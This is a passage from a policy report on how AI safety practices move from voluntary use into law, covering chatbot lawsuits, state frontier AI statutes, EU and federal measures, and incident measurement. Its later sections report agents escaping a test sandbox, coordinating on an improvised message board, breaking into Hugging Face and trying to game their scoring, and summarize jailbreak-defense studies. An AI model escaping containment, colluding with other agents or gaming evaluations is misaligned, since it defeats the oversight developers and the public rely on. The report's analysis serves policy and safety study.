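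OpenAI published a post the same day about improvements it hoped to make, such as better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services, and it introduced parental controls in September. After meeting the company about the suit and other reports of harm to children, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by its response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Both companies changed their products far sooner after a lawsuit than a carmaker could redesign a car. But attorneys general and legislators were pressing them at the same time, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

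The Raine case has not reached trial. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a trial judge was assigned, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports. By July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). A federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself is proceeding separately. In April, the judge in that case refused to pause it for the related state case, according to *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026).

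### California v. OpenAI

States have begun to sue as well. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 suit includes product liability and negligence claims. On October 14, eight more states filed coordinated suits. These states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

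The suit that Bonta filed on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is mainly about testing. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on the state's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models and tested them in an environment they could escape, without monitoring that would have revealed the escape, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

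When he announced the suit, Bonta compared AI with cars and toys and said companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The reply was a press statement, not a legal defense, but it resembles the tug owner's position in 1932. Even if every lab has the problem, a court could decide that they have all been too slow to fix it.

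The suit is less than three weeks old, and OpenAI has not announced any change in response. Bonta only repeated his accusations in his November 22 newsletter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*.

California's choice of laws makes its case easier in some ways, because it does not have to prove that a missing safeguard killed or injured a particular person. A California appeals court had also extended nuisance law considerably in 2017 by upholding the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. And the state can use OpenAI's own promises against it. The complaint alleges that the company assured the public its tests were closely monitored and then broke its internal policies.

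A voluntary commitment can therefore become enforceable without a mandate if a company claims to follow it and does not. But companies that make specific promises face the most risk, because an attorney general has much less to cite against a developer that makes none.

### Whether voluntary AI standards already count

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, even against a developer that never promised to follow them. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, and a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can help them decide. Kierans and colleagues add that good records of safety work would reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. *The T.J. Hooper* supports part of their argument because it lets a court demand more than an industry's usual practice.

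However, the tug case concerned a single cheap device that either worked or didn't. The federal framework describes how to manage risks but sets no pass mark, so two developers could both follow it and end up with very different safeguards. If most frontier developers publish safety frameworks, that is good evidence that a reasonable developer would publish one, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular filter should have caught a particular conversation. The Pinto case is also a reason to doubt that records always help the company that keeps them.

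**Causation** is the hardest thing to prove. Plaintiffs must usually show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If a feature prevents a certain share of the deaths that occur without it, that share is also the chance that it would have saved a victim who lacked it and about whom nothing else is known. Statistics alone are therefore enough only if the feature prevents more than 50% of those deaths. Three-point seat belts prevent 45% and frontal airbags 12%, so both fall short. People injured in cars can still prove causation with evidence about their own crash, such as its speed and direction. Nobody has a comparable figure for a chatbot's suicide safeguards, and a person's state of mind is much harder to reconstruct than a collision. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about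 suicide for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Courts also haven't settled whether **software is a product**. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became dangerously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. The judge in Garcia's case similarly allowed claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, explains that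 this is one of the standard tests for a defective product. If courts refuse to treat chatbots as products, plaintiffs can still claim negligence, but they must then prove carelessness.

Companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech. Character Technologies did, and the judge said she was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her decision. Social media companies have relied instead on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected that defense in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. In March 2026 the first jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said the platforms had damaged her mental health. Section 230 should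 be even less useful to chatbot companies, because their own models write the words.

**A user's own acts** may break the causal link between the company and the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued by a woman over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. GM made a related argument in *Larsen* and lost because crashes are foreseeable. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. Courts may readily treat self-harm as foreseeable once a user has talked about suicide for months, but they may be less willing to treat a crime the user never mentioned that way.

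For the most serious risks, even a strong claim may come too late. Kierans and colleagues note that the damage from a nuclear accident or an AI catastrophe could exceed what any industry could pay, and a company has less reason to fear a judgment larger than its assets. The wrongful-death suits concern crisis responses and age checks, so they put little direct pressure on developers to accept outside audits or let a government test a model before release. California's suit comes closer, but it concerns how OpenAI contained its own tests.

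New statutes could strengthen private claims. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish a lack of reasonable care. Four of the eight suits described in the motion to coordinate the California cases already rely on this doctrine, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). But a federal statute could also weaken private claims, either by blocking them outright, as some bills in Congress might, or by giving developers a choice of safeguards that a court then protects, as in *Geier*.

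## Which AI safety practices have become law

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add mandatory outside audits in January 2028. No American law yet requires developers to let outsiders or the government test a frontier model before release. The European Union has stricter rules, which cover many of the same companies.

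### Company policies and pledges

Outside testing was one of the earliest of these practices. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire money or computing power. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that both staff and outsiders would test their models before release. The pledge set no standard that models had to meet, and each company could choose its own testers.

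Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level would require. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. The number of signatories later grew to 20, and by March 2025, 12 of them had published one, according to METR, which evaluates AI models. That share, 60%, is close to the 71% of new vehicles that carmakers planned to equip with stability control when NHTSA wrote its rule.

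Government testing also began as a voluntary practice. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute had no power to demand access or delay a launch.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators later used the same threshold.

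### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain models, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader and stricter bill than SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.

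The law's heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires them to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
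- send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months;
- report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a simpler report with each model, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

SB 53 codifies an existing industry practice. According to its findings, major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them disclosed enough. The findings don't describe incident reporting as an existing practice, so that duty was probably newer to the industry.

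Under the law, a company that already had a framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it or making a misleading statement about it. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the company still writes the framework. The law requires it to describe how it sets its danger thresholds but does not specify what those thresholds should be. A federal car safety standard, by contrast, sets the same pass mark for every carmaker.

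*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends starting with mandatory disclosure. It warns that rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A similar argument supports letting NHTSA wait until a car technology matures, except that NHTSA could usually study crashes without first needing a disclosure law.

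SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, which will partly determine how much evidence the law produces. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. It is unclear whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, since it injured nobody.

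### New York and Illinois follow

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

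The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to section 3 of the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The original date was 90 days after the bill became law, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027. Some comparisons also use outdated definitions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, but the amended act uses more than 50, the same figure as California.

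The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law is very similar to the other two laws apart from its audit provisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
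|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Lead time | 3 months | About 12 months | 6 months; 18 for framework and audit |
| Model covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
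| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

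All three lead times are far shorter than the four years carmakers typically received. Developers didn't have to redesign a product or retool a factory, and many already had the main document. Illinois gives them the most time for the audit, the duty that was least common as a voluntary practice.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can seek these civil penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private citizens no new right to sue. Publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may therefore matter more to a developer than the fines.

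New York's law could become stricter without another vote. The new office within its financial regulator may adopt further reporting and publication requirements, such as rules on what developers must disclose after an incident.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together work as a national standard because developers sell the same models nationwide. State seat belt laws had a similar effect. The comparison works well for frameworks, since a framework that a company publishes for California can be read by people everywhere.

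### What an Illinois audit checks

Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the Illinois audit as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience with experts in frontier model safety.

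The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. The audit report must describe:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any significant departures from the requirements, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve;
3. the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority;
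4. the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

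The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, although DLA Piper calls these audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons and to delay release if the model scores above 50%. If a model scored 40%, the auditor would check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score, and reviewed the result before release. The auditor would not have to decide whether 50% is a safe limit or whether a better test would have produced a higher score.

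Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering all of the developer's obligations under the act. The audit in the Senate's text is narrower, because incident reporting and whistleblower protection appear in other sections. An auditor might still examine them as part of the company's internal controls, but the law doesn't clearly require it.

The audit's value will also depend on how auditors interpret the "generally accepted auditing standards" that the law requires them to follow. The phrase comes from financial auditing, where auditors have had decades to agree on what a proper audit involves. Comparable standards for AI safety are only beginning to develop. Even so, the audit fills one gap in the other two laws. California and New York forbid a developer to break its own framework, but without an audit they would often learn of a violation only through the developer, a whistleblower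 or a visible failure.

### Proposals for outside evaluation

Massachusetts could be the next state to act. Its Senate has approved a provision on independent evaluations, and House and Senate negotiators have until January 5, 2027, to agree on a final bill. Such a requirement would go further than the Illinois audit.

California legislators have also considered encouraging outside checks on AI models without requiring them. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and a certified developer could have used its certification as a defense in injury lawsuits. That defense would have weakened those lawsuits, much as *Geier* protected carmakers that had chosen an option in a federal standard.

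States have mandated chatbot safeguards directly. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 has required a similar procedure since January 2026, along with regular reminders to minors that they are talking to a machine. These laws address a well-publicized harm to identifiable people. They require only that a procedure exist, and don't specify how often it must work.

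### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, five months before California's law did.

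The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives details that the Act leaves out about how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still meet the duties and show in some other way that they do.

The code requires companies to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. This comes closer to requiring independent evaluation before release than anything in American law. But the exceptions are broad, and a developer that doesn't sign the code may argue that its own testing is enough.

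For the first year, the European Commission could not fine developers under these provisions. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

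The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate compliance or a serious risk. This differs from routine government access before release, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch.

### Federal testing and the September accord

American federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government up to a month before release to vet the most advanced models for national security risks. Developers can decline to take part, Newsday (2026) reports.

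*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials discussed the testing framework with the main developers at the White House in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, advocacy groups sent Trump ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking him to release it. Secrecy makes this arrangement hard to compare with the automatic braking pledge, whose test anyone could read. Some secrecy may be necessary, since published details of a weapons test could help someone misuse a model, but that risk doesn't explain why the government would need to hide the general terms.

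On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI made a broader promise. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) uses "super intelligence," the administration's term for advanced AI, and others call the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These names appear to refer to the same agreement, since the date, signatories and main commitments match.

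The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff with enough authority to oversee them, outside audits, and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the agreement's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

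The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and on December 3 it agreed dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
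| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The White House said the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in, which helped prompt the latest push for safety measures.

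The accord's deadlines come sooner than the braking pledge's, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. But the braking pledge specified a test and the share of vehicles to be equipped, and NHTSA published each maker's results. The accord lets each company set its own minimum standards. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the five milestones requires a company to publish the findings. A company could therefore meet every deadline without showing the public that its models had become safer.

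The accord may still make a mandate easier to pass. If six of the largest companies hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it, they will have less reason to call audits impractical. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", according to Duball.

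Congress has not turned any of these promises into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing program before release. Opponents in the Senate have so far stopped legislation on pre-release access. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June 2026, has provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. But Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse in September and that Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

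### The dispute over preemption

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar language to a defense bill failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states that had them.

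That order does not cancel any state law. Preemption normally requires a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law despite the administration's strong opposition to such laws, as Levi and colleagues note.

In its National Policy Framework for AI, the White House has since asked Congress for a statute that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Supporters of preemption argue that developers shouldn't have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules. That concern is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for frontier safety, because the three states have adopted nearly the same definitions and duties.

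The ten-year ban would have blocked state AI laws without putting a federal safety standard in their place, whereas the 1966 car safety act limited state standards but also created an agency to write federal ones.

The state laws allow a bargain closer to the one in 1966, because each lets its state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, this option mainly covers incident reporting. Illinois offers it for the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires outside audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. The September accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because it isn't legally binding.

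### From voluntary use to law

The next table gives the dates for the six practices in the United States. For practices that no law yet requires, the wait is counted up to December 2026.

| Practice | First voluntary use or promise | First state law signed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | September 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2.3 years |
| Reporting incidents | No clear industry practice | September 2025 | January 2026 | – |
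| Third-party audit | October 2024 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 3.2 years |
| Independent evaluation before release | March 2023 | None | – | More than 3.7 years |
| Government access before release | 2024 | None | – | About 2 years or more |
| Required technical safeguards | By 2022 | None for frontier models | – | 4 years or more |

The audit date is when Anthropic promised to commission regular outside reviews of whether it was following its own policy. Most of the industry made no such promise until the September 2026 accord, almost three months after Illinois passed its law. Illinois therefore required audits before they were common practice, which is unusual for a codifying rule, and gave developers time to arrange them.

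The median wait of 16 years for car safety features counts federal rules covering every new vehicle of a given kind, but no federal law requires any of the six AI practices. The waits in this table are therefore better compared with the wait for Wisconsin's seat belt law, which took effect about six years after belts first went on sale. AI frameworks still became law more than twice as fast, partly because a state can require a document much sooner than it can require a change to a product.

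## Evidence of harm and company positions in AI

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws before anyone could measure how much harm these models do or how much of it any safeguard prevents. Lap belts also became compulsory before good crash data existed. A state doesn't need such evidence to require a company to publish a document, but a rule requiring a particular filter would be harder to justify, because somebody would have to show that the filter works.

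### Substitutes for crash data

The 2004 estimate for stability control needed only four counts of crashes that police had already recorded. Each car's make and model year showed whether it had the system. The nearest equivalents for AI are incident reports under state law, public incident databases and evaluations.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a confidential portal for incident reports, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the reports from public-records requests, so outside researchers can't study them. Researchers would learn little from them anyway, because the law defines an incident narrowly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that a report needs little more than a date and a brief summary. A developer doesn't have to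 state how many people used the model.

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, about ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 rate. A gap this large suggests that the totals depend heavily on what each project counts and how it searches.

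Even the trend within one database can mislead. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, a pace of almost 600 a year. But editors found some of them in older reporting, and one cluster came from a concentrated effort to collect news from Kosovo.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. If growing interest among journalists then raised the share passing one filter from 50% to 75%, the count would rise by half with no change in harm.

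Some harms pass these filters much more easily than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that databases capture sudden, shocking events more readily than slow harms such as emotional dependence. Large companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. ChatGPT is among the most widely used AI products, so OpenAI's high count may reflect ChatGPT's popularity more than its safety.

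The obvious correction is to divide incidents by usage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for AI insurance, attempts this with an index and lists the index's flaws. Public attention to AI grows with use, so reported incidents may rise even if the technology gets no more dangerous. Companies' counts of banned accounts depend on how hard the companies look for abuse and include cases where the company prevented the harm. The banned-account series also has no data for 2023 and only an estimate for part of 2024.

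Evaluations have a clear denominator because the tester chooses how many prompts to send. But a test that finds a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests can't measure how often real users make such requests, how many of those users would act on the answers, or how many would try another model if refused.

### Why nobody can calculate a safeguard's effect

Suppose a researcher wanted to apply the stability control formula to a chatbot's suicide safeguards. She would need to count the deaths they might prevent and some other outcome they shouldn't affect, among users with the safeguards and users without them. Several things stand in her way:

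- **Missing records.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs and details of the system involved. Without these, she often can't tell which safeguards were running.
- **No comparison group.** A developer can switch on a hosted safeguard for everyone at once. Comparing the months before and after would mix its effect with changes in the model and its users.
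- **No control outcome.** Police files contain thousands of crashes that stability control shouldn't affect. There is no agreed equivalent for chatbots.
- **Adaptation.** A ditch doesn't look for a way around stability control, but people who want help with a crime will reword their requests or try another model.

A developer could solve some of these problems by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first. For a harm that affects one user in a million each year, a reliable test of a safeguard that prevents half the cases would need roughly 47 million users in each group for a year. The largest chatbot companies have enough users, but they would have to withhold a protection they believed in from half of them and then find out who had been harmed.

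Without random assignment, a large effect would still mean something. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how strong a hidden difference between the groups must be to explain a result away. If harm is *RR* times as common without the safeguard, the hidden difference must raise both the chance of lacking the safeguard and the chance of harm by a factor of at least

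*RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1))

For harm that is twice as common, this comes to about 3.4. A bias of that size is possible but not trivial. But the formula can't correct for unreported incidents, and the range of possible answers widens as their share grows.

None of this helps with catastrophes, because if no model has caused one, both groups have zero cases. The same paper suggests logging near misses, meaning failures caught before they did damage, as aviation does through a confidential reporting system. Near misses are probably the best hope for measuring safeguards against severe harm, but a company that looks harder will find more of them, so a rising count could be a good sign.

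### What safeguard studies have measured

The best studies so far measure precursors to harm, such as whether an attack gets a dangerous answer. In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a test of filters that check both what users type and what the model writes. Of 10,000 synthetic attacks on a Claude model, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 24%. In a public challenge the next month, 339 people attacked a system with these filters, and four got through all eight levels within a week. A January 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a version that reduced wrongful blocking to 0.05% of real traffic and held up well in 1,700 hours of attacks.

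Other defenses have done much worse once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, retested 12 published defenses, not including Anthropic's filters. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A safeguard's measured effectiveness therefore depends on how capable the attackers who tested it were.

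The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute compares the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method for getting past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one's. They still found such a method for every system they tested.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. After an update, replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of OpenAI's standards about 65% less often. These figures are closer to crash data than the results of any laboratory attack, because the conversations were real and OpenAI knew how many there were. But OpenAI wrote the standards and graded its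 own product, and it measured replies rather than what happened to the users.

NHTSA's early forecasts of airbags' benefits relied on tests with dummies and were far too high. A filter that stops 95% of attacks in a test could likewise prevent a much smaller share of real harm, especially if the most capable attackers are also the most dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the agents. But agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later OpenAI announced that its test had caused the intrusion.

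*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an evaluation group, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organization. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the attackers seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

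The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Because there were so many, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any important removals. They also admit that some decisions about the text were affected by their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

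Even this much detail doesn't show how well any safeguard works. Greenblatt's summary (2026), published under the same title, confirms that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. It attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased model. That doesn't prove Sol was better behaved, because these shares also depend on how many agents ran on each model. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would address them. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

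The incident also exposed a gap in California's reporting rules. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's emergency services office, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* claims that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception and this one tested hacking. They consider the requirement that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to meet.

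A database built from California's mandatory reports could therefore omit the best-documented AI incident of the year. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, but nobody outside the companies knows how many others have happened.

### Which policies followed from it

Legislators had been working on frontier AI for years before the July incident, so later laws and proposals were not necessarily responses to it. The table separates actions that cited the incident from those already under way.

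| Date in 2026 | Action | Connection to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Illinois governor signs SB 315 | None, since the attack came days later |
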